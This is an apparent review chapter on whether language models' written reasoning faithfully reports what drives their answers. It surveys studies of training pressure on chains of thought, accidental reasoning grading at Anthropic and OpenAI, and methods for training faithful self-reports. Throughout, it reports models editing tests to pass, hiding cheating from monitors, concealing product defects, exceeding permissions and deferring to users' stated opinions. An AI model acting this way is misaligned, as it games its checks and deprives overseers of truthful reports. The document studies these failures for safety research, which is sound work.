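Without the penalty, training mostly reinforces open cheating on both tasks. With the penalty, 30 of the 32 rewarded attempts at the easier task are honest, so the model mainly learns to solve it. In the only two rewarded attempts at the harder task, the model cheated without mentioning it, and training makes this behaviour more common. The behaviour can then spread to the easier task, since the same weights handle both.

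This would explain why the penalty helped at first and concealment came later. More generally, Baker and colleagues argue that any bad behaviour that survives will be the kind the monitor misses, and that how much survives depends on whether good or bad behaviour is easier to learn and better rewarded.

A penalty on reasoning text is therefore most likely to improve behaviour when honest solutions are easy to find and the training is brief. Developers can also penalise the action itself and remove the reward for cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes training environments that the company added after the model had taken actions such as exceeding its permissions. These environments rewarded the model only for avoiding such actions, not for finishing the task, so it would have gained nothing by taking the same actions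 more covertly.

The cheating in OpenAI's experiment was also unusually easy to hide, because editing a test takes little planning and the monitor could not see the edit. Baker and colleagues think that more complicated cheating may be much harder to carry out without writing about it, which fits Emmons and colleagues' argument that a model has to write out what it cannot otherwise work out. They expect this difficulty to shrink as models become able to do more without writing.

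The result complicates the case for process supervision, which, as Baker and colleagues note, people have generally regarded as the safer approach. Penalising signs of cheating is a form of process supervision. Unlike Lightman's grader, though, OpenAI's monitor was used to train the model that wrote the text, and it could not check whether the model would follow a harmless-looking plan.

### A reward model that cannot see what caused the answer

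Ordinary training can put similar pressure on explanations. Most chat models go through preference training, which favours responses that score well. A second network, called a reward model, assigns the scores in place of a human judge, and it receives only the prompt and the response. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested what happens when the scores depend partly on the response's account of how the answer was reached.

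The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and they told it not to rely on job stereotypes. For a counterfactual test, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the job with a neutral word such as "person". Before they trained the model on these tasks, having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of responses that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points.

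Choosing between responses was enough to show which ones the reward models favoured. One model scored correct answers lower when the chain of thought mentioned using the book. When it picked the best of 16 responses to each algebra problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain was legitimate, because picking the best response also raised accuracy when the solution was missing. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. Stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap between sentences with and without the job grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions of bias rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

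The researchers then sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained the language model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue pointed to without mentioning the cue, and did not give that answer when the cue was missing.

To fix this, they gave the reward model information about what had caused the answer. Whenever removing the cue changed the answer, they added an acknowledgement to the response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A more selective version added the acknowledgement only if the cue had changed the model's answer to the one the cue pointed to. The percentages of unfaithful explanations were as follows.

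| Training | Algebra, smaller reward model | Algebra, larger reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary preference training | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| With confessions | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| With selective confessions | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ferreira and colleagues also ran all these tests with the model answering by majority vote over 16 responses. Across both sets of tests, ordinary preference training made explanations less faithful in six of eight comparisons. The two exceptions were both on the pronoun task with the smaller reward model. Most of the increases in the table are small, but with majority voting the rate on algebra rose from 27.2% to about 34%.

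Adding confessions lowered the rate in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary preference training. The rate always ended up below the original model's on pronouns, but it never fell back to the original level on algebra with majority voting.

The confession appeared whether or not the response had already admitted using the cue, so keeping quiet no longer helped and relying on the cue was itself penalised. The model could give up stereotypes without making the sentence worse, since either pronoun would complete it, but giving up the solution meant getting more problems wrong. This probably explains why the remedy worked better on pronouns. A similar difference seems to separate the gradient penalties that changed what image networks relied on from the attention penalties that did not. The method also requires someone to know which cue to remove and to remove it cleanly, which Ferreira and colleagues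 acknowledge can be difficult.

### Training that scores only the answer

Training can change a model's chain of thought even if the developer never scores it. In late 2025, Jacob Drori and colleagues trained language models with penalties that applied only to the final output. For example, when they penalised outputs for mentioning that the model had used a form of cheating to complete a task, the chain of thought stopped mentioning it as well.

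They proposed two ways this spillover could happen. First, the model uses the same weights to write the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes a kind of sentence rarer in the answer can make it rarer everywhere. Second, the model writes the answer after the reasoning, and is less likely to mention cheating in the answer if it hasn't in the reasoning. High-scoring attempts therefore tend to leave the cheating out of the reasoning, and training reinforces the whole attempt.

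Each route has a possible fix. Developers can use one model to reason and another to write the answer, or apply the penalty only to the words of the answer. Drori and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, these fixes gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability (how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions).

Later experiments with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, showed that the habit could carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Training rewarded the models for following leaked information, such as a user's stated opinion, and penalised them for revealing that they had done so in the summary shown to users. On tasks they had not trained on, including medical questions, the models still followed the leaked information, and their reasoning seldom mentioned it. The models could do all these tasks without written reasoning,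 so the finding may not apply to misconduct that a model has to plan in writing.

Spillover is a problem for any explanation requirement that governs only what the public sees. Suppose a bank trains its loan model never to mention postcode in refusal letters. If the model's reasoning also stops mentioning postcode, while its decisions still depend on it, the bank's auditors lose evidence they might have found in the reasoning. In Young's tests with misleading hints, words related to the hint often appeared only in the reasoning.

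Baker and colleagues had warned about shared weights and several weaker pressures. For instance, if users compare responses after reading summaries of the reasoning, their choices will reward reasoning that summarises well. Even fixing only the faults that a monitor reveals could gradually favour cheating that the monitor misses, though Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this.

### Two accidents

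In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. Anthropic had trained two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the same fault in place.

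Code that checks only whether a spreadsheet has the right total would ignore the reasoning text, even with access to it. But some of the rewards came from preference models, and Anthropic accepts that the error would have subjected the chains of thought to some supervision. It does not know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning.

When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model's performance on mathematics problems did not drop, so it was not using the exact wording to carry hidden information. This test would not reveal anything the model left out of its reasoning. Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without being detected. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic interprets this as a modest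 gain in the model's control over what its reasoning contains.

The accidental grading could have contributed to that gain. But Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error, and Mythos Preview was also much more capable. Only a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error could separate the two explanations.

OpenAI searched its past training with a new detection system and found that some graders had accidentally been given access to the chains of thought of the attempts they scored. This affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The company showed a draft of its findings to an outside AI safety group, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses how reassuring the findings are.

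OpenAI first checked whether seeing the chain of thought changed graders' scores. Graders that saw it agreed with graders that did not about as often as two graders without access to it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions.

OpenAI then used a monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). The score is based on tests of whether an observer can tell from the reasoning, for example, that a change to the input affected the model's behaviour, or that its output has some property such as cheating. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of the widely used Thinking model.

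In further experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. The deliberate grading did not change the features of the reasoning text that OpenAI examined, such as how confident it sounded.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with the company's analysis, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal such as seeking power in 0.1% of the chains of thought that the grader reads, and loses reward only in those cases. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the share of all attempts in which the model would lose reward this way is

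0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. The model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its monitorability score stayed the same. Frontier training runs are so large that even this small share might amount to more reinforcement learning than almost any research on the subject has used.

The comparison between graders is too coarse to rule this out. If different instructions alone make two graders disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice a further 1% caused by the reasoning. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similarly worrying material. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to keep revealing attempts at harmful actions. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that a model had bad goals.

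Redwood's agreement also depended on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish some of its evidence. The review calls OpenAI's post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects selective reporting.

Redwood thought it very plausible that two other influences had affected the models' reasoning more than the accident had: spillover from training on outputs, and inheritance from older models, since developers train new models partly on their text. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The accidents make a large and obvious effect from light grading unlikely, but because of these other influences, they do not provide a comparison with models whose reasoning was free of such pressure.

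### Leaving the text ungraded

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on chains of thought and leave them unrestricted for monitoring. Unrestricted reasoning may contain material that a company cannot show to users, so a separate model could summarise the reasoning or remove that material. OpenAI advises "extreme caution" even with light supervision, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

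Under a similar rule, Anthropic does not train models against monitors that read their reasoning or activations. The two exceptions are the accidental exposure and some training examples that it selected using filters with access to the reasoning. Anthropic compares its monitors to a test set, which researchers keep out of training so that the final score is informative. When a monitor reveals a subtle problem, Anthropic looks for the cause, builds a simple evaluation that reproduces it, and trains on data that differs from both the evaluation and the original cases.

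Other developers have graded the text for limited purposes, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language.

A developer who neither rewards nor penalises the reasoning text may have to release a slightly less capable model or pay more to run one. Baker and colleagues call this a "monitorability tax". In their experiment, a small amount of grading produced a model that solved more tasks without cheating more often, and a developer who leaves the text ungraded gives up that gain.

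Critics can also object that leaving reasoning text ungraded preserves whatever faithfulness it has but gives up a way to improve it. The tests with hints showed that ungraded reasoning can still be unfaithful. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, and points out that the counterfactual tests researchers use to measure faithfulness could also serve as training objectives. A developer could change the factors in the prompt that a chain of thought gives as decisive, and reward the model if its answer changes as the reasoning implied.

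Such a reward depends on whether the text matches the behaviour, so better-sounding text alone would not earn it. The model could change its account to fit its decisions (revelation) or its decisions to fit its account (replacement). But a test based only on factors the text mentions would miss the influence of a postcode that the text leaves out.

Baker and colleagues do not rule out such training. They suggest that developers might grade only part of the chain of thought, or add a measure of faithfulness to the reward if researchers can find a reliable one. OpenAI presents its recommendation as provisional until someone finds a way to train the text without teaching models to hide their intent.

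## Training models to report their own reasons truthfully, 2025 to 2026

The warnings against grading reasoning text mostly concern rewards for how the text reads. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead trained models to give explanations that matched what they did. Researchers have to work out the correct explanation from each model's own behaviour, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and an explanation that is faithful for one may be false for the other.

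### Finding out the reasons first

One approach is to measure what drives a model's decisions and then train the model to report it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. The models classified short texts, for example by judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. For each text x and the label ŷ that the model gave it, the researchers hid one word w at a time and calculated the word's influence:

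I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w).

Doi and colleagues measured a word's influence on a model's answer by hiding the word. If the model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95% chance of being negative, and a 40% chance once "hate" is hidden, the influence of "hate" is 0.55. They treated the most influential word as the correct explanation and trained on 50,000 such examples. They trained separate versions to explain by naming the word, blanking it out of the sentence, or editing the sentence so that the label would flip.

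To test an explanation, the researchers edited the text as the explanation indicated and checked whether the model's label changed. On tweets, when the larger model explained its label by naming a word, its explanations passed 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. When it explained its label by editing the sentence, the rate rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. The gain for naming a word is better than it looks, because often no single word decides the label. Even the explanations the researchers constructed for training passed only 30.4% of the time. Training on the correct labels alone did not help.

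Only the explanations counted towards the training loss, and Doi and colleagues report no significant change in how well the models classified texts. However, their figures show that in one case, training to name important words lowered the larger model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 81.5% to 59.7%. Its explanations of those labels passed the test more often (28.1%, up from 18.5%), but because so many labels changed, part of that gain may come from decisions that now depend more heavily on a single word.

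Researchers can avoid having to measure a model's decision rule by training the model to follow one they chose. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. Quiet surroundings might count twice as much as natural light, for example. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy, and further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate. The improvement extended to decisions the researchers had not trained them to make.

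In another 2025 study, Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what an internal feature represented, how changing particular activations would alter the output, and which words in the input had influenced it. They used existing interpretability tools to determine the correct answers. Models generally explained their own computations better than other models could, even more capable ones. A model that outperforms a more capable observer is probably using some information about itself, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have explained themselves with a theory that any observer could have applied.

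### Rewarding reports that pass a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test can supply the reward when nobody knows the decision rule. Cheah and colleagues inserted either a single word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used their I = M (influence equals mention) test as the reward. An explanation scored 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average 0.5.

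The researchers scored the trained models by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentioned 80% of the insertions that influenced it and 20% of those that did not would score 0.6. Both models scored near zero before training. Afterward, Llama scored 0.664 with hints and 0.536 with inserted words, while Qwen scored 0.607 with hints and 0.404 with inserted words.

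Cheah and colleagues also trained copies of the models simply to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became about as good at detecting influence, but when they explained an answer they still tended to leave the influence out. Some wrote that the word had not affected their decision. Learning to detect an influence was therefore not enough to make the models disclose it. (The paper gives exactly the same two scores with hints for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.)

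The reward adjusted only the words of the explanation, which the model wrote after deciding. But the same weights produce the decision, and Cheah and colleagues had recorded only once, from the original model, which insertions affected the decision. If the decisions changed during training, the reward could favour mentioning an insertion that no longer had any effect. They did not measure this drift, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions moving towards the old records rather than from better disclosure.

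Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a second model, the simulator, to judge whether a model's reasoning was informative. The simulator reads a question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. Training rewards the reasoning if the prediction is right. Unlike Plunkett's method, this does not require knowing the true decision weights.

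In the main experiments, the question contained a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the simulator had to predict the model's answer with the cue removed. Reasoning that gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer helps the simulator predict a different answer, but misleads it if the opinion did not influence the model. The reward does not discourage the model from deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning shows that it did.

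Reinforcement learning has very little to reward when a model never mentions cues. So when the reasoning misled the simulator, the researchers had the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly. They then trained the model towards the rewritten text and away from the original. This was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The average length of the reasoning barely changed, from 137 words to 133, while reinforcement learning alone increased it to 187.

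Hase and Potts measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a cue had changed the answer. Their score was

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared),

which is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. On general-knowledge questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 35 points higher after training than at the best setting of reasoning effort without it. On four other sets of questions the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. On one of these, natural language inference, the monitor caught 87% of influenced answers instead of 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

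Asking for honest reasoning was less effective than training for it. The researchers gave the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 prompts that requested an exhaustive account, defined faithfulness, or described the simulator's test in detail. Describing the test worked best, but it scored 25 points lower than training.

Training changed the answers little. Accuracy usually moved by no more than two points, and a monitor that saw only the answers did no better after training than before. The experiments with cues are therefore unusually clear evidence that training revealed reasoning the model was already doing. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. The original model called it a minor matter and answered no. The trained model wrote that eating the doughnut would normally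 count as unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and also answered no.

The results were weaker when a language model altered the questions more freely, for example by asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, it rose because the model's answers had become more consistent, and so easier to predict without reading the reasoning. This is closer to replacing how the model answers than to making its explanations more truthful.

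### Routing the answer through the text

A hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer without passing through the chain of thought, because the model still has access to the prompt while it writes the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried to weaken this direct route without rewarding any particular report. They kept the ordinary task reward and changed how training adjusted the model's weights. In their most successful method, CoT Gradient, only the computation at the words of the chain of thought contributes directly to the adjustment. Another method hides the prompt from the answer during the adjustment, so that the answer has to depend on the chain of thought.

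Jia and colleagues first trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could earn most of the reward without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and seldom mentioned them. All four methods they tried made the model mention the guess much more often in its reasoning. One of them, CoT Gradient, also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong, so the model had partly stopped relying on the guess.

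In a second task, some training methods increased disclosure without improving behaviour. Larger versions of Gemma repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing the tests they could see. Under every method, the models learned to return a stored table of the expected answers, and they passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Their reasoning almost never revealed the table under ordinary training, but it did so far more often under CoT Gradient and two of the other methods.

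These measures of disclosure are fairly generous. On the arithmetic task, Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the guessed number appeared in the reasoning. On the programming task, they counted reasoning that contained code for the table. The number or the code could alert a monitor, but a model can write either without acknowledging that it is taking a shortcut.

### The mutual-information reward

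Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, which does not require anyone to choose a cue or a monitor. The reward is based on mutual information, which here measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already does. An earlier paper from the group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, showed that monitoring cannot work without this information. The information is not sufficient, though, because a monitor may fail to extract it or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

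During training, the model makes n attempts at the same prompt x. Attempt i consists of reasoning z<sub>i</sub> and an output o<sub>i</sub>, which is |o<sub>i</sub>| words or word pieces long. Its reward is

r<sub>i</sub> = (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|) × [log p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − log((1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>))].

The first term is high if the output was likely given the reasoning that preceded it. The second is the output's average likelihood given the reasoning from each attempt at that prompt, including the attempt that produced it. The model calculates these probabilities itself, so the method needs no second model during training.

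Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming task, one honest and one that cheats by storing the answers to the tests. To keep the numbers simple, each program counts as one word. In one version, both attempts begin with the same vague remark about writing a function. In the other, the honest attempt works through an algorithm and the cheating attempt describes the stored answers.

| Output and reasoning | Probability after its own reasoning | Probability after the other attempt's reasoning | Average | Reward |
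|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program, vague reasoning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | log(0.20/0.20) = 0 |
| Cheating program, vague reasoning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | log(0.30/0.30) = 0 |
| Honest program, specific reasoning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | log(0.60/0.35) = 0.54 |
| Cheating program, specific reasoning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | log(0.70/0.40) = 0.56 |

Vague reasoning earns no reward because swapping it between attempts would make no difference. Specific reasoning earns a reward whether or not the model cheats. The training also caps the rewards for the most informative quarter of attempts at each prompt, which focuses the training on reasoning that reveals little.

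The formula does not depend on what the words mean. If the model wrote "I'll solve this properly" before every cheat and "I'll store the answers" before every honest solution, it could earn the same rewards as in the table, but a monitor reading the text would be wrong every time. This kind of private code is a serious risk for any objective that rewards only a statistical connection.

Anwar and colleagues discourage private codes by limiting how far the trained model can depart from the original model in what it outputs after a given piece of reasoning. They measure the departure with the chi-squared divergence,

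χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability,

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose the original model wrote honest code 90% of the time after "I'll solve this properly" and cheated the other 10%. If training changed these figures to 85% and 15%, the divergence would be about 0.03. If it reversed them, the divergence would be about 7.1. In the main coding test the limit was an average of 0.4 over whole programs, and the penalty grew whenever the model exceeded it.

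The limit allows the model to change which reasoning it writes. A model that used to write vague remarks and then cheat can start working through algorithms instead, which will change its programs even if each kind of reasoning still leads to the same kind of program. The researchers could have limited changes in the overall mix of outputs instead, which would have preserved the model's behaviour more directly but allowed private codes whose effects cancelled out on average.

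Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways that a model that cheats behind vague reasoning can earn more reward. It can describe the cheat (revelation), or it can describe a real solution and then write it (replacement). Even if every attempt becomes honest, the programs still differ in detail, so reasoning that describes them continues to earn a reward. The objective does not favor either route, and the result depends on what the original model already tends to write.

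### What changed in the coding test

For the coding test, Anwar and colleagues first trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible tests on short Python problems without alerting a monitor that read the reasoning. They selected the version that cheated most, counting an attempt as cheating if its program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. They then trained this version with the mutual-information reward, with no reward for correct programs and no feedback from a monitor, and tested it on 192 new problems.

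| Training | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Same reward without the limit on divergence | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

In 1,000 attempts, the original model would cheat about 863 times, and the monitor would miss about 851 of those cheats. After the full training, the model would cheat about 266 times, and the monitor would miss about 167. If the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheats, it would have missed about 262 of the 266. Less cheating and better detection therefore both reduced the number of missed cheats, but the monitor still missed most of the cheats that remained.

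The extra honest passes came mainly from replacement. The researchers had each model write programs from the other's reasoning. The original model solved 12.0% of the problems when it continued from its own reasoning and 47.6% when it continued from the trained model's, almost as many as the trained model did (48.2%). The trained model solved only 10.8% when it continued from the original model's reasoning. The original model could already turn good reasoning into good code but had rarely produced such reasoning.

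This is also good evidence that the reasoning text was part of the computation. However, the replacement raised the share of the trained model's attempts that failed even the visible tests from 2.5% to about 25%, since honest attempts at hard problems often fail. Without the limit on divergence, more than two thirds failed.

The evidence that training made the model reveal its cheating comes from the cheats that remained after training. The monitor might have caught more of these only because the trained model cheated on problems where cheating was easy to spot, or because it had switched to more obvious methods. To test this, the researchers looked only at problems on which both the original and trained models had cheated. The monitor caught 37.8% of the trained model's cheats on these problems, compared with less than 2% of the original model's. The researchers also looked at one common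 kind of cheat, in which the program checks for an input from the visible tests and returns a stored answer. The monitor caught 42.4% of these cheats by the trained model and less than 2% of those by the original model.

In another check, a language model judged that the reasoning matched what the program did in 6.8% of attempts before training and 78.6% afterwards. Among the trained model's cheats, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 where reasoning and program matched, but only 6 of the 56 where they didn't. Before training, the model had often described a general solution and then written a program with stored answers. On the same kind of problem, the trained model was more likely to describe what it was about to do. Revelation predicts this result, but a comparison of groups cannot show that any particular cheat would have happened anyway.

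Another experiment had similarly mixed results. A customer-service version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to conceal product defects after training on documents that described such concealment and a monitor that would punish it. After training with the mutual-information reward, the model denied a known defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and disclosed the defect in 74.6%, up from 17.3%. A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before this training.

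Anwar and colleagues also trained a model that nobody had taught to hide anything, using three collections of harmful requests. On one collection, SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 21.9% before training to 22.8% after. But a monitor that read part of the reasoning became better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. Its balanced accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A large change in behaviour cannot explain this gain. Cutting the reasoning short affected the response about as much as before training, so the reasoning predicted the response somewhat better but did not clearly influence it more.

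### Whether models learn more than the test

A model trained on a measure of faithfulness might learn to satisfy the measure without learning to report its reasons. The main way to check is to test the model on new cases. The gains usually held on new questions but were much less reliable when the kind of influence changed.

Cheah and colleagues obtained scores of up to 0.691 on two question sets kept out of training. Hase and Potts trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general-knowledge questions, and its monitoring score rose by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. Training also helped with six cues that the larger models had never seen, and bigger models gained more. The 4-billion-weight and 235-billion-weight versions of Qwen3 both started at 35% on unseen cues, and the smaller model reached 61% while the larger reached 70%.

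Those cues all pointed towards an answer, but Hase and Potts also tried cues that pointed away from one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. These changed the model's answer almost as often, but training raised the monitoring score only from 53% to 57%, versus 34% to 72% for cues that pointed towards an answer. They suspect this is partly because language models struggle with negation. Neither of their two forms of training carried over to the other, so learning to report cues did not help with freely altered questions.

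Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between training on inserted words and training on hints. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on inserted words, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had learned part of a general rule. Training Llama on hints did not transfer to inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model that had learned to check what changed its answer should be able to report a word, a hint or a warning, so these failures suggest that the training partly teaches models which kinds of thing to mention.

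By contrast, Doi and colleagues found that a model that had learned to name the most important word also became better at blanking it out and at editing sentences to flip the label, although those tasks require very different text. Naming words also improved on unfamiliar classification tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points after training on tweets, but blanking and editing mostly did not. Doi and colleagues argue that the model did not learn a fixed trick, because it named words like "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" or "Google" for news. That evidence is weak, since a model that always picked the word most typical of a label would do the same.

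Jia and colleagues report the best result for a kind of influence that was absent from training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints in the test. Models trained ordinarily and models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about equally often and were equally accurate without them. As ordinary training went on, the model's reasoning mentioned the hints less and less. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning still mentioned the hint in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it at the end of training. The model could not have learned a formula for admitting to hints, because the training problems contained none.

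The most obvious way to game the mutual-information reward is to copy the output into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found copied material in 34.7% of the trained model's reasoning on the coding problems. Deleting it only slightly lowered the share of cheats the monitor caught, from 37.4% to 35.6%. In reasoning without any copying, the monitor caught 27.3%, a larger drop but still far above 1.4%. Length did not explain the gain either, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats by a model rewarded for writing reasoning of about the same length.

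Length mattered more in another experiment, for which the researchers had trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning. This training made the text less complete and harder to follow. The mutual-information reward recovered 56.3% of the lost quality on difficult science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. Three language models from different companies all rated the reasoning as better, but simply rewarding longer reasoning improved the ratings just as much. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested how well any of the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

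Even if the mutual-information reward passed these checks, it would not be enough to give the refused loan applicant a truthful explanation. It compares attempts at the same prompt, so it favours reasoning that reveals what the model will do, but it does not test what the model would have done with a different prompt. The model that learned to favour Canadian borrowers approved nearly all of their applications, so an account that named nationality would have predicted the recommendation no better than one that praised the applicant's finances. CoT Gradient might not have helped either, because nationality already affected most recommendations through the reasoning text, which misdescribed nationality's role.

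Counterfactual training addresses this problem directly, because its reward depends on what happens when the nationality or the postcode changes. It can do this only for factors that somebody thinks to vary, and the results with warnings and inserted words give little reason to expect reliable reports about other factors. Jia and colleagues point out that their method could be combined with such rewards, since it changes how the model learns from a reward, not the reward itself.

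## Models that need less written reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Training a model to write truthful reasoning helps only if the model does its important reasoning in writing. Models have mostly had to do so on hard tasks, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute with before it writes each word. Since 2024, researchers have built networks that avoid this limit, and ordinary models can now do much more reasoning before they write anything. In late 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, both reported that models were becoming harder to monitor.

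### Reasoning that stays in the activations

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ends each pass with a list of 768 numbers, which it uses to choose one word piece from about 50,000. Only the chosen piece goes back to the first layer, and it can carry at most about 15.6 bits of information (log₂ 50,000). In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), a method that skips this choice and feeds the list of numbers back in as the next input. It does this several times before the model returns to writing words.

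They trained GPT-2 on problems with written steps, then replaced the steps with these continuous thoughts one at a time, starting with the first. The training loss covered only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts were not trained to resemble the steps they replaced.

| Task | No steps | Written steps | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic puzzles that require a search | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

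Written steps were still better for mathematics. In the logic puzzles, the model had to find a route through a web of invented categories. When the researchers made it switch back to words early, it gave substantial probability to several possible next steps. A continuous thought can apparently represent several routes at once, whereas a sentence usually describes only one. If so, no single written step would faithfully report that thought. The model, GPT-2, is very small by current standards, and the puzzles were artificial.

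Recurrent depth, or looping, gives a model more computation by running some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each word. In February 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a model with 3.5 billion weights that had two opening layers, a repeatable block of four layers, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, each word passed through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Easy questions needed few repetitions, but accuracy on school mathematics kept rising with many more.

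With either design, a reader would see only the answer to the sum ((7 × 8 − 19) × 6 + 45) ÷ 3. A model with enough layers for two operations per pass has to write 37 and 267 before it reaches 89. If it ran the same layers three times before writing, it could do six operations and write 89 at once. A Coconut model would still need three passes, but it would carry the intermediate results forward as lists of numbers rather than as text.

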